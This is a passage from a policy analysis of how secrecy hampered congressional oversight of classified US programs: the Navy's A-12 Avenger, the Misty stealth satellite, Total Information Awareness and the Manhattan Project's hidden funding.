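The Pentagon's inspector general, Susan Crawford, endorsed Beach's report but was harder on Betti. Abba writes that Beach's team considered Betti's actions appropriate, but Crawford concluded that Betti should have made the Navy or the contractors show what was wrong with Christle's analysis before accepting their assurances. Abba admired Betti and thought this was unfair. Crawford had the better argument, because Betti had already objected to Hafer's forecast in October, so Christle's warning was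 the second independent one in six months. Crawford found no evidence that anyone in Cheney's office had deliberately suppressed Christle's warning.

Beach also found that Garrett neither knew about large further overruns nor had reason to expect them. This conclusion is harder to accept, because Garrett had objected to Hafer's draft and Beach was working for Garrett. Perhaps Garrett believed the Navy's rebuttal, as Betti did.

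Garrett forced one admiral to retire early, and he censured and reassigned Calvert and Elberfeld. Betti resigned days after Crawford testified to the House Armed Services Committee on 10 December.

Congress had learned about much of the trouble from the companies' accounts. General Dynamics reported a $450 million loss on the Avenger for the second quarter of 1990, while McDonnell Douglas, which had agreed to share profits and losses equally, reported none. In October Les Aspin, the committee's chairman, cited published reports of the difference when he asked Crawford to investigate. Shareholders' need for accurate accounts had helped alert Congress, but only after the contractors had admitted the problems to the Navy.

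Secrecy continued to obstruct Congress after the cancellation. In April 1991 GAO, Congress's audit office, testified that it still lacked the access it needed to analyze the program. The Pentagon had only recently offered restricted access. Cheney told Congress that he had presented the best information he had "in good faith" and later found it was inaccurate.

### The cancellation

On 14 December 1990 Cheney told the Navy to show why he should not end the program. By then the program's managers expected the development contract to cost $7.5 billion, plus $0.9 billion for the government's own work. The Cost Analysis Improvement Group put the total at $10.6 billion. The group's estimates ranged from $9.5 billion to $17.4 billion, depending on its assumptions about the first flight and how much work would remain after it.

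Cheney met Garrett and a few other senior officials at the Pentagon on Saturday 5 January. Garrett argued for a bailout. Cheney's spokesman said that whenever Cheney asked what it would cost, "he was told that no one could be sure." After about six hours of discussion, Cheney decided against the bailout. On Monday 7 January the Navy terminated the contract for default, saying that the companies could not deliver an acceptable plane on schedule.

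No Avenger had flown when the program was cancelled. Congress had appropriated about $6.7 billion for it, and the Pentagon had spent about $3 billion, according to GAO's *Information on the A-12 Default Termination* (1991). The contractors had received $2.69 billion of the money spent. The Navy demanded $1.35 billion back, but the Pentagon postponed collection to avoid putting extreme financial pressure on them.

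The contractors sued, arguing that the Navy had withheld facts vital to their work. In 2011 the Supreme Court left that claim unresolved because trying it could have exposed military secrets. The two sides settled in 2014.

### Would an open program have been stopped sooner?

Managers of openly run weapons programs also hide cost overruns. GAO's *Defense Weapons Systems Acquisition* describes a general culture in which officials "sell" programs to protect budgets, jobs and careers. The auditors thought it might be unreasonable to expect sponsors in such a culture to report realistic costs that could get their program cancelled. In 2026 GAO reported that the Pentagon was still struggling to deliver weapons on time and at a reasonable cost.

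Cheney reviewed the C-17 transport, which was not a secret program, together with the Avenger. Betti's memorandum of April 1990 did not identify any cost risk in the C-17. By December 1992 the C-17's unit cost was among those that "continue to spiral upward", according to GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (1992). Unless the C-17's problems began after the review, the reviewers missed them, and secrecy was not the reason.

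The way the Avenger warnings stopped also supports this reading. Elberfeld, Calvert and Betti all had access to the program and knew about a higher estimate. Calvert didn't need a security rule to keep the overrun from Cann. Secrecy also didn't make the plane too heavy or the composites difficult to work with.

But secrecy probably did delay the discovery. Christle's office needed only a day or two to find the overrun once it could read the reports, and D'Angelo's forecasts had been above the ceiling since July 1989. With the same access it had to other large contracts, the office might have warned of the overrun about eight months earlier. The contractors received an average of about $75 million a month over the life of the contract, so eight months of work cost about $600 million. An earlier warning would not necessarily have saved all of that, since Cheney took seven months to end the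 program after the contractors' admission.

Officials might also have ignored an earlier warning, as they ignored Hafer's. But Betti discounted Christle for being new to the Avenger, and Christle was new because the security rules had kept him out. If Christle had been analyzing the program every month since 1988, Betti would have needed a different reason to believe the contractors over him.

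## The Misty stealth satellite, which senators opposed but could not discuss

The Avenger lasted as long as it did partly because warnings did not reach the people who could act on them. The Senate Intelligence Committee, however, knew the purpose and cost of Misty, a spy satellite that the CIA reportedly designed to be hard to detect. The committee voted unanimously to end the program in two successive years, but failed both times, and the program continued until 2007.

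The US government has never publicly confirmed that Misty existed. The senators objected on the public record but did not name the program. NPR's *John Pike discusses funding for a controversial intelligence satellite program* (2004) introduced the dispute as one over a program no official would name. Misty's name, purpose and price all come from journalists and outside researchers.

### A satellite that amateurs found

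Most of what is public about Misty's origins comes from the historian Jeffrey Richelson's book *The Wizards of Langley*. An excerpt appears in the National Security Archive's *The Spy Satellite So Stealthy that the Senate Couldn't Kill It* (2004). By his account, the Reagan administration decided in 1983 to develop stealth satellites because it was worried about Soviet anti-satellite weapons. CIA engineers then developed Misty. Officials kept information about it in ZIRCONIC, a special compartment within the highly secret system that protected other spy satellites.

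CIA analysts supported the idea, arguing that Soviet radars and cameras were unlikely to track the satellite. But access to the program was so restricted that the engineers did not consult the Naval Research Laboratory, which had experience tracking satellites. Richelson thought the laboratory's staff might have reached a different conclusion.

The space shuttle Atlantis released the first Misty on 1 March 1990. Within weeks, American and Soviet sources reported that it had malfunctioned and would soon burn up. But three amateur observers in Europe and one in Canada found it about 500 miles up, in an orbit that matched no other American military spacecraft, and watched it maneuver. They lost track of it around November. A decade later, another observer concluded from military tracking data that it had still been in orbit in May 1995. The satellite was evidently less stealthy than its designers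 had hoped, though it may have become harder to find later.

Richelson said that a second satellite followed in 1999. Congress was arguing about the next one.

### The objections of December 2004

The intelligence committees write an authorization bill, which approves programs and sets limits on them, but the appropriators provide the money. By late 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee had been questioning this program for four years. The administration, the House Intelligence Committee, and the appropriators in both houses still wanted it.

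On 8 December 2004 the committee's vice chairman, Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia, told the Senate that he would vote against that year's intelligence authorization because of one program. He called it "totally unjustified and very wasteful and dangerous to national security". He said the Senate had voted twice to end the program, and the appropriations negotiators had overruled the Senate each time. His speech is in the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* (2004).

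Ron Wyden of Oregon, another member of the committee, gave more detailed reasons:

- Several independent reviews had found that the program did not fill any major gap in intelligence.
- The country's adversaries had changed their practices and capabilities, which weakened the original case for the technology.
- Other programs, some of them already running, could match it at far less cost and technical risk.
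- Independent estimates showed that it would go far over budget.

Wyden added that the committee had also been concerned about how the main contractor was to get the work.

Robert Mayo had made much the same case against the Manned Orbiting Laboratory in 1969, but he could name the competing satellite and compare prices in a memorandum to Nixon. Wyden had to leave out the program's name, purpose and price, as well as the alternatives, so senators who had not been briefed could not check any of his claims.

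Rockefeller, Wyden, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin, all Democrats, refused to sign the compromise that House and Senate negotiators had reached on the authorization bill, but the Senate passed it.

### How the program became public

At first, the senators' caution led outsiders to guess wrong about the program. Intelligence experts speculated that it was a satellite system that might be able to destroy attackers, according to Democracy Now!'s *Sen. Rockefeller Warns Against Top-Secret Spy Program* (2004). The defense analyst John Pike warned that even defensive weapons in orbit could start an arms race. Rockefeller's word "dangerous" may have encouraged this speculation. His spokesperson said the next day that he had meant the waste of money was dangerous. She or he also said that security officials had approved his reference to the program in advance. In 1965, people who knew little about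 the Manned Orbiting Laboratory had also suspected it was a weapon.

On 11 December the *Washington Post* reported that the program was a stealth satellite and that its projected cost had risen from $5 billion to nearly $9.5 billion. The *New York Times* ran its own front-page story the next day. The senators had not mentioned these details in their speeches.

The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that month that unclassified publications had already described the program in some detail, and that a Russian space magazine had discussed it earlier in the year (FAS, 2004). A foreign government interested in American satellites could have read about Misty before most senators had heard of it. The program's price and the dispute over it in Congress were probably the more important news.

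The NRO soon asked the Justice Department for a criminal investigation of the leak, according to Democracy Now!'s *Senate Democrats Protest Top Secret Spy Satellite Project* (2004), though the Associated Press later attributed the request only to "an unidentified government agency". Fox News' *Justice Asked to Probe Spy Satellite Leak* added that the Senate Ethics Committee might have to determine whether Rockefeller, Wyden and Durbin had disclosed sensitive information.

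Starks (2007), in *Fight Over Secret Satellite Program Is Revived*, recalled that Republican leaders considered disciplining the senators, but he did not report that they did so. The threat was still a warning to other briefed members, since Rockefeller faced it even though he had not named the program and his office had cleared his words with security officials.

### What briefed opponents could do

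The senators could question officials in closed hearings, and they removed the program from the secret schedule of amounts that accompanies the authorization bill. The full Senate passed the bill. But Wyden said he wished more of his colleagues knew the details, which suggests that many senators had voted to end the program knowing little or nothing about it. Those senators were unlikely to fight for the cut once negotiators from the House and the appropriations committees objected.

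Recruiting those colleagues was slow. Wyden invited them to the committee's offices for a briefing, but he could not tell them beforehand what it was about or how much money was involved. Rockefeller said that if the program came up again the next year, he would probably ask for a closed session of the whole Senate. There he could have made his full case to every senator, but not to the House, where the program had some of its strongest support.

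Neither senator could appeal to voters. Opponents of an unclassified program can publish its cost and ask people to write to the legislators who fund it. If Rockefeller had done that with Misty, he would have risked his access to classified information and possibly his seat on the committee.

The program's supporters could defend it without a public debate. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told Starks that contractors who benefit from a secret program have security clearances, while outside critics do not. Lockheed Martin, reportedly the lead contractor, could discuss the satellite privately with the appropriators, although the company would not comment on it.

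Congress also had few people to do the checking. In 2008 Senator Daniel Inouye, a senior appropriator, said that the majorities on the Intelligence Committee and his own committee each had one professional staff member reviewing the NRO's budget. FAS quoted the remark.

But secrecy only partly explains why the senators lost. The legislators who kept the Misty program going were also briefed, and they disagreed with the Senate Intelligence Committee about its value. Congress often funds publicly known weapons programs that well-informed critics want to cancel. Secrecy mainly prevented Rockefeller and Wyden from getting outsiders to pressure Misty's supporters in Congress. It is unclear whether outsiders would have sided with the two senators, since three years after the September 2001 attacks many voters might have liked the idea of an invisible spy satellite.

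### The case for the satellite and for hiding it

Misty's supporters said very little in public, so others have had to reconstruct their case. Many governments know when American satellites will pass overhead and can hide what they are doing until the satellite has gone. A satellite they could not track might see what they would otherwise hide, and it would be harder to attack. After China tested an anti-satellite weapon in January 2007, Aftergood expected lobbyists to argue that the Chinese couldn't shoot down the new satellite.

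Secrecy was easier to justify for Misty than for most programs, because a government that learns about a hidden satellite can search for it or keep its own most sensitive equipment under cover all the time. Even the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns against unnecessary secrecy, conceded in *The Stealth Satellite Mystery* that satellite stealth "seems to be properly classified, for the most part".

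That is a good reason to hide the satellite's orbit and how its stealth worked, but a weaker reason to hide its $9.5 billion price, because knowing the price would not have helped anyone find it. However, publishing the price would have revealed that a large new program existed, which officials also wanted to hide.

The critics also had good reason to question the satellite's usefulness. By 2004 the government was more worried about terrorist cells and underground nuclear sites than about Soviet bases. Hiding a satellite doesn't enable its camera to see underground.

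### The cancellation in 2007

The reform bill that the Senate was debating when Rockefeller spoke created a new official, the Director of National Intelligence, with more power over the spy agencies' budgets. Lewis writes in *FIA joins Misty on SpySat Budget Scaffold* that the first director, John Negroponte, reviewed Misty in 2005 along with Future Imagery Architecture, another troubled satellite program. That September Negroponte cancelled the part of Future Imagery Architecture that was to take ordinary photographs, but Misty continued.

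His successor, Mike McConnell, took office in February 2007. On 19 June he told an intelligence conference on workplace diversity that people had advised him to "kill a multibillion-dollar program" and fire somebody important in his new job. He said he had just done the first, and joked that he was still looking for somebody to fire. He refused to name the program.

*Spy Chief Kills Costly Secretive Satellite Program*, an Associated Press report carried by Fox News, identified the cancelled satellite program as the next generation of Misty. The AP said it had separately confirmed the cancellation. Three outside analysts also told Starks that McConnell had probably meant Misty. One of them, Loren Thompson, consulted for defense contractors and said he had heard it from someone in the industry.

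Starks observed that McConnell, like the senators in 2004, had talked about a secret program without naming it. John Murtha, who chaired the House appropriations subcommittee on defense, was annoyed that McConnell had taken members to a secure room to tell them about the decision and then mentioned it in public.

Peter Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, doubted that the program was gone. He said that its allies in Congress could restore the money and that the White House had not sent a revised budget. He also wanted to know what would replace the satellite, when and at what cost. His question was fair because the remaining program for new imaging satellites was in trouble. Arms Control Wonk's *Sayonara, Misty* (2007) cited a report that it had gone "back to the drawing board". McConnell apparently ended Misty without a replacement ready, whereas officials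 had kept the CIA's OXCART spy plane until its replacement was flying.

Representative Heather Wilson, a Republican on the same committee, said other programs could use some of the technology, but she would not say which. Part of Misty may therefore have continued in secret, and outsiders have no way to find out.

### Did the leak help to end it?

McConnell's announcement came two and a half years after the *Post*'s story. In the meantime, the appropriators had kept funding the program, and Negroponte had reviewed it without ending it. Any public pressure from the leak was not enough to end the program in those years.

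By 2007 many of the people who had protected Misty had left or changed their minds.

| | Position in 2004 | Position in June 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| House Intelligence Committee | Supported the program | Had moved money away from it |
| House and Senate appropriators | Funded it | Would not comment |
| Pentagon leaders | Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and his intelligence chief, Stephen Cambone, reportedly supported it | Both had left, and Cambone's successor was skeptical of their intelligence projects |
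| Head of the intelligence agencies | Porter Goss, the CIA's director, reportedly supported it | Goss had left, and McConnell ended it |

Democrats had also won both houses of Congress in November 2006, and Rockefeller became chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. But Wilson, a Republican, agreed with McConnell's decision, so it was not simply partisan. She told the Associated Press that most of the people involved had reached the same conclusion at about the same time, based on "cost, schedule and performance", and that the main reasons predated McConnell's arrival.

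Two senators later gave similar reasons while arguing about how Congress should oversee intelligence. In September 2008 Christopher Bond, the Intelligence Committee's senior Republican, said that the program McConnell had boasted of killing did not work. His remarks accompanied the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 655* (2008), which he sponsored with Rockefeller. Inouye replied in the Congressional Record (2008), also without naming the program. He said that Bond's committee, the appropriators and the intelligence agencies had all supported it at first, and that new officials later found it unaffordable.

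The rising price and the change of officials explain the cancellation better than the leak does, because Wilson, Bond and Inouye already knew from secret briefings what Misty cost. The leak may still have helped a little, since anyone who defended the satellite after December 2004 had to defend a publicly reported price of $9.5 billion. Aftergood, who had followed the dispute from the beginning and had reason to credit publicity, thought that McConnell had "concluded on his own" that the program should end.

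## Total Information Awareness, ended in the open budget and continued in the secret one

Ron Wyden could not name Misty when he argued against it in December 2004. A year earlier, he had helped lead a successful campaign against Total Information Awareness (TIA), a Pentagon research program whose managers gave speeches about it. In September 2003, less than a year after most people had first heard of TIA, Congress passed a law cutting off its funding. But the law made an exception for a secret intelligence program, where some of TIA's software continued under new names.

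TIA resembled an AI project more closely than a spy plane or a space station did. It consisted of software, data and small research teams, so another agency could take over the work just by funding it.

### What DARPA was building

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays companies and universities to do speculative military research. In January 2002 it set up an Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral. He believed that people preparing an attack would leave traces in ordinary records when they applied for visas, rented cars or bought airline tickets, and that software could find the pattern. He and a colleague, Brian Sharkey, had brought the idea to the Pentagon soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

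The office managed 16 research efforts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*. Some researchers wrote programs to search large databases for links among people, places and events. Others worked on machine translation of foreign documents and broadcasts. A project called Genoa II was developing tools to help analysts and officials anticipate attacks. DARPA hoped to combine many of these tools in one prototype system within three to five years.

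The search software could be used on many kinds of data. David Jensen of the University of Massachusetts developed his with databases of physics papers and films, and used it to predict whether a film would earn more than $2 million in its opening weekend. Jensen told Sniffen (2004), in *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies*, that Poindexter's staff liked this work because the data involved people, organizations and events. Software that could be adapted from studying films to finding terrorists could also be used on any other records a government agency held.

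Jensen acknowledged that such searches could produce many false positives. Suppose a program wrongly flagged one in every thousand of 200 million adults. It would make suspects of 200,000 innocent people.

By March 2003 DARPA was testing some of the tools on real information. An Army intelligence center at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, was trying them on data about Americans that intelligence agencies could already lawfully use, and DARPA had tried others on information from prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. But DARPA tested one of the main database projects with fictitious data.

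### How publicity turned Congress against it

Congress had paid little attention to TIA before the press did. The defense spending acts for fiscal year 2003 did not name it, although DARPA's published budget papers described the research.

In late 2002 the *New York Times* columnist William Safire warned that the government would record every purchase, prescription and website visit in a "computerized dossier", according to Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*. He thought this could happen within weeks, but DARPA was still years from a working prototype. His worry about domestic use was more reasonable, because the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, Edward Aldridge, had said that the finished technology might go to law enforcement agencies.

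Aldridge put TIA's cost for the year at $10 million, which covered only the work of combining the tools. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, calculated that the related research brought the total to $112 million, and the Congressional Research Service later counted $137.5 million from DARPA's budget papers.

Poindexter made the program harder to defend. He had resigned as President Reagan's national security adviser over the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to support rebels in Nicaragua. At the end of July 2003, the press reported that his office was also funding an online market where people could bet on events such as terrorist attacks, and he resigned in August. Wyden told Government Executive, in *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003), that the market gave him another reason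 to keep pressing. But the Senate had already voted in mid-July to stop the research, so the news about the market can't explain that vote. It more likely weakened the program's defenders in the final negotiations with the House.

### The restrictions of February 2003

Wyden's first restriction became law on 20 February 2003 in a large spending act, *H.J. Res 2 (Public Law 108-7)*. Research money would stop after 90 days unless the Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General and the Director of Central Intelligence jointly sent Congress a report explaining the spending, how well the system was likely to work and how it would affect privacy. The President could waive the deadline if he certified that meeting it was impracticable and that stopping the research would endanger national security.

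The officials met the deadline on 20 May with the Department of Defense's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), so the research continued. The program's new name replaced "Total" with "Terrorism". Nextgov's *TIA report addresses privacy concerns* (2003) quotes the report's explanation that the old name had "created in some minds the impression" that the Pentagon wanted dossiers on US citizens.

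Congress also ruled that once any component was ready for use, no agency could deploy it or "transfer such program or component to another department" until Congress had specifically authorized its use and provided money by law. Agencies could still deploy it in lawful military operations abroad or in foreign intelligence work "conducted wholly overseas, or wholly against non-United States persons". The restrictions covered components that the Pentagon had already transferred elsewhere. So legislators had foreseen, seven months before Congress closed Poindexter's office, that the work might continue at another agency. But the rule on transfers applied only to components ready for use, and much of TIA was unfinished research.

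### The appropriations act for fiscal 2004

In July the two houses passed different versions of the next defense spending bill. The House version let research continue but kept the limits on using it against Americans, while the Senate version banned the research. The White House budget office objected that the ban would deny the country "an important potential tool in the war on terrorism", according to KDnuggets (2003).

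The negotiators chose the Senate's position. In their joint statement, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), they directed that Poindexter's office "be terminated immediately". DARPA could keep only the research on war games, early detection of biological attacks, and automatic translation. The Senate approved the bill 95–0 on 25 September, and it became law five days later.

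The operative text is section 8131 of the act, *108th Congress Public Law 87*. It has three parts:

1. No money "in this or any other Act" may go to TIA. But this limit "shall not apply to the program hereby authorized for Processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism, as described in a classified annex.
2. Agencies may deploy or implement those tools only in lawful military operations abroad or in lawful foreign intelligence work "conducted wholly overseas, or wholly against non-United States citizens".
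3. "TIA" includes "any successor program" at any agency and the individual components that DARPA had developed.

The third part is broad enough to apply to almost anything that grew out of Poindexter's research, whatever its name, so an agency that wanted to continue the work had to rely on the exception in the first part. Most people could not tell what that exception covered, because the description was in the secret annex.

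The final wording was weaker than February's in two respects. It replaced "persons", which also covers permanent residents, with "citizens", and it omitted the rule on transfers. CBS News reported in *Pentagon Terror Spy Lab Closed* that the February restriction was due to expire on 1 October, the day after the new act became law.

A close reading of the announcement showed that some work would continue. Ted Stevens, the chairman of the Senate Appropriations Committee, said the agreement moved the surveillance program out of DARPA but did not eliminate it. A senior Senate aide told CBS that some of the software would go to foreign intelligence agencies, but could not say which software, which agencies or how much money because that was classified. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* quoted David Sobel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as saying that closing the office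 does not end the government's data-mining efforts but "drives them underground."

Wyden was more satisfied. He told Government Executive that TIA "is no more" and that "the lights are out." He knew about the exception and said it would not allow spying on law-abiding Americans on American soil.

### Basketball and Topsail

Five months later, Sniffen reported for the Associated Press that some of Poindexter's projects had gone to intelligence offices. Congressional officials would not say which. People with direct knowledge of the contracts told him that the transferred projects included some of the 18 on finding links in data, which had been among the most controversial.

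Sniffen also described the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), an office that funded computer research for all the intelligence agencies. It was inside the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. ARDA had only eight technologists, but it could sponsor a large program because companies and universities did the research.

It already had a similar program. In September 2002 ARDA had awarded $64 million in contracts over three and a half years for software to extract intelligence from huge collections of data. At least six of the companies and university researchers with those contracts had also worked for Poindexter. Congress left that program alone, so even a complete ban on TIA would not have ended this kind of research.

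In *TIA Lives On* (National Journal, February 2006), the reporter Shane Harris identified two TIA components that had moved to ARDA. One was the prototype system meant to tie the tools together. In late 2002, Hicks & Associates, a consulting firm owned by the defense contractor SAIC, had won a $19 million contract to build it. After Congress acted, Sharkey, by then a Hicks executive, wrote to the firm's subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that they could continue much of their work, which they would now call "Basketball". Another Hicks employee reminded the staff that "TIA has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion."

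The second component was Genoa II, which became "Topsail". Harris had documents for some of this and relied on unnamed sources for the rest.

| Finding | Documents | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Hicks continued work on the prototype as Basketball | Sharkey's e-mail; a public Pentagon paper that described Basketball in the same words as the 2002 contract | Confirmed it |
| ARDA was the new sponsor | The Pentagon paper placed Basketball's tests at a center that ARDA ran jointly with SAIC | Named ARDA as the sponsor |
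| Basketball had full funding until at least September 2004 | The Pentagon paper | Not needed |
| Genoa II became Topsail | A government press release of October 2005 on a $3.7 million contract for SAIC, which described Topsail almost exactly as officials had described Genoa II | Confirmed the change of name and the move to ARDA |
| Some of the 18 link-finding projects survived | None published | Told Sniffen so in 2004 |

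The evidence for Basketball is therefore strong, and the evidence for Topsail is nearly as good. According to SourceWatch, two officials had also told *Newsweek* earlier that month that TIA's core survived as Topsail. Harris considered Basketball the core, so the sources agreed that important parts of TIA had survived but disagreed about which part mattered most.

The transfer was easy because Hicks kept its contract work under a different sponsor and did not have to move a factory or recruit a new team. Secret work on the Manned Orbiting Laboratory's camera, by contrast, had required new contracts and plans for a new spacecraft.

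### Was it a compromise or a disguise?

On one reading, Congress made a lawful compromise by ending a research program that might have searched Americans' records and keeping tools for studying foreign terrorists. The public law contained the exception, Stevens had described the transfer accurately, and Wyden accepted foreign intelligence work. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that had fought TIA, noted the secret program and its limits on domestic use but still called the vote a "resounding victory".

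On this reading, even the Hicks e-mail had an innocent explanation. Congress had forbidden anyone to spend money on TIA, so a contractor working under the exception had good reason to stop using the name.

The other reading is that secrecy undid a public decision. Harris wrote that officials had stopped TIA "in name only" and apparently changed the names to hide the projects. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told Sniffen that the congressional action looked like "a shell game". Basketball supports this reading better than Genoa II does, because Congress had authorized "tools" and Basketball was an "end-to-end prototype system". Critics had feared a complete system more than any single tool.

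Still, "in name only" overstates how much of TIA survived. DARPA had wanted about $169 million for the program in fiscal year 2004, and the projects it could openly keep accounted for $51.2 million of that, according to IEEE Spectrum. The remaining projects accounted for almost $118 million. The two contracts Harris found were worth less than $23 million over several years, and Hicks had probably spent some of its share before Congress acted. The secret budget may have contained much more, but some researchers clearly lost money. Doug Lenat, whose company had worked for Poindexter, told Sniffen that the closure left an "enormous seven-figure deficit" in the company's budget.

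By early 2006, Topsail was also "in the process of being canceled due to lack of funds," a spokesman for the Air Force laboratory that managed its contracts told Harris. Officials could apparently end the secret version without another public fight.

The transfer did more harm to outside oversight. TIA had included research on protecting people's privacy, and Harris reported that this work may have been cut back or dropped after the move. He found no evidence that the NSA had used the tools in its warrantless eavesdropping on Americans. Robert Popp, Poindexter's former deputy, told him that the NSA had not done so as part of TIA's research, but could not speak for what the agency had done separately. In 2003, advocacy groups had found TIA's true cost, but they could not check whether ARDA obeyed the limit on domestic use.

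Even Wyden struggled to get a public answer when he asked intelligence officials at a Senate hearing in February 2006 whether several of Poindexter's projects had moved to other agencies. John Negroponte, the Director of National Intelligence, and Robert Mueller, the FBI director, said they did not know. Negroponte's deputy, Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA when ARDA took over the projects, offered to answer in closed session. Wyden sat on the Intelligence Committee, so he may have already known the answer and wanted an official to give it publicly.

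The transfer itself was more likely a lawful compromise, because Congress had explicitly authorized a secret program and at least one senior appropriator knew that work would move there. The classified annex could settle the question. If it described the prototype and Genoa II, ARDA was continuing work that Congress had approved, but if it described only a few separate tools, Basketball was probably a forbidden successor program.

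The annex could not show whether anyone later broke the limit on domestic use. To find out, investigators would need records of what data ARDA and its contractors ran the software on, including during tests. Congress had limited "deployment or implementation" but had not said whether testing on Americans' records counted as either.

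## The Manhattan Project, which continued after its first reason was gone

The five programs described so far all ended, at least officially, so they can't show how often secrecy keeps a program going. The Manhattan Project, whose name some current proposals for a government AI project borrow, was the secret American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Most of its scientists had joined to beat Germany to the bomb. By late 1944 American intelligence had learned that Germany was nowhere near having one, which gave the United States an occasion to stop, but the work continued, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the following August.

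### Two billion dollars without a debate

President Roosevelt approved research on uranium in October 1939 because he thought the country could not risk letting Hitler alone have atomic bombs, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). In mid-1942 he brought in the Army Corps of Engineers to manage full-scale production. Several countries did atomic research during the war, but only the United States went on to production, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Nuclear Secrecy. On 28 December 1942 Roosevelt approved what became an investment of more than $2 billion. The report he was considering itemized only $0.5 billion of it, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office.

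An early planning paper, now at the National Security Archive, recommended that the Corps of Engineers sign contracts for more money than it had, and that Roosevelt then ask Congress for at least $315 million in early 1943. Until 1944, however, the project largely used money that Congress had voted under other headings. In his February 1945 *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary Robert Patterson told Henry Stimson that the money came from the Corps' appropriations and from a fund called "Expediting Production", which Patterson supervised.

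By 1944 officials no longer thought they could get by on diverted money. Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who traced the appropriation, says in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that they worried the work was going too slowly and Germany might be ahead. Stimson and a few colleagues met privately with House leaders and then with a few senators. They brought General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, to the House meeting, where he made a strong impression. One senator learned of his meeting by telephone an hour beforehand and was instructed not to tell even his staff where he was going. Another, Elmer Thomas, later wrote that he had never heard of fission before that day.

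The officials asked the leaders to hide the money and discourage questions about it. Congress then voted $800 million for the bomb under the heading "expediting production". Seven or eight of its 531 members knew what the money was for, fewer than the twelve who may hear about a waived special access program today. Edmondson read the floor debates in both houses and found that nobody questioned the item. Committee members asked about cadet training and the ratio of officers to maintenance staff in the air forces.

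Leaders also told other members that the bomb money was part of the war effort and should not be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. House Speaker Sam Rayburn saw a briefed member looking guilty as he talked to a reporter. Rayburn took the reporter aside and told him that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter didn't.

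The project was less secret than this story suggests. Officials opened more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). The Federation also says the project set the pattern for later secret programs, including their black budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

### The members who asked

A project that employed 120,000 people was hard to hide. The War Department was having trouble recruiting enough workers, and constituents complained to members of Congress about waste and expensive housing. Patterson told Stimson that members were growing restless because of the cost and because they could find out nothing officially. Complaints were reaching Congress, as in what McCubbins and Schwartz later called fire-alarm oversight, but members could not enter the sites to investigate.

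Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, led a committee that investigated waste in war spending. When he asked about the project in 1943, Stimson persuaded him to leave it alone. Truman was pressing again by March 1944. After the War Department refused to let him investigate, he wrote to Stimson that the responsibility for any waste "rests squarely on the War Department". The department also refused when his committee decided to visit the site near Pasco, Washington, where the project made plutonium.

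Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee for military appropriations, was more persistent. He toured military sites at his own expense looking for waste, and when the Army would not let him into Oak Ridge, Tennessee, he realized that something unusual was happening there. Early in 1944 Patterson talked him out of insisting on a visit. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview* that he had advised Stimson on how to keep a congressman, quite possibly Engel, out of Oak Ridge.

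In February 1945 Patterson asked another House subcommittee for permission to move more War Department money into "Expediting Production". He told its members in closed session that the project had cost about $1.2 billion so far and was vital to winning the war, and he declined to answer several other questions. Nobody objected, though Engel was furious that he could not get details. Engel had already written to Stimson, and Patterson thought that even dictating such a letter to a stenographer was indiscreet.

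Patterson and Groves went to see Engel and two friendlier Republicans, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson told them that he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that highly qualified people such as Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, supported it and some of the country's most capable companies were doing the work. The legislators therefore had to judge a billion-dollar program by the reputations of the people and companies involved. Engel replied that he had a duty to find out what the money was for and would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

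Engel had some leverage, because the House was due to debate the subcommittee's report within days and he could have raised the subject on the floor. Taber and Wigglesworth suggested showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads, housing and factories. Patterson recommended this to Stimson, expecting it to satisfy Engel for the time being. Patterson also proposed that the congressional leaders choose two senators and two representatives "of outstanding discretion and reliability" for a tour.

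Roosevelt approved a visit to Oak Ridge for Engel and a few colleagues. Edmondson believes that Roosevelt died before the visit and that Truman had to approve it again. Groves later wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money, though Edmondson warns against taking Groves's stories at face value. In any case, a breakdown of land and housing costs might have exposed a crooked contract, but it could not have helped Engel decide whether the country still needed the bomb.

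### Byrnes's warning

On 3 March 1945, about a week after Patterson wrote his memorandum, James Byrnes warned Roosevelt about the political danger. Byrnes headed the Office of War Mobilization, which coordinated the war economy. He wrote that if the project failed, it would face "relentless investigation and criticism."

Others in the government had the same worry. Jack Madigan, a War Department official who went with Patterson to see Engel, had written in a status report that Congress would not investigate the project if it succeeded, but "if it doesn't, they won't investigate anything else." On 15 March Stimson talked to Roosevelt about a memorandum from a man who had heard rumors of extravagance and feared that the project was "a lemon". When Stimson published his diary entry in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947), he removed the man's name and remarked that people who were not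 fully informed often held this opinion.

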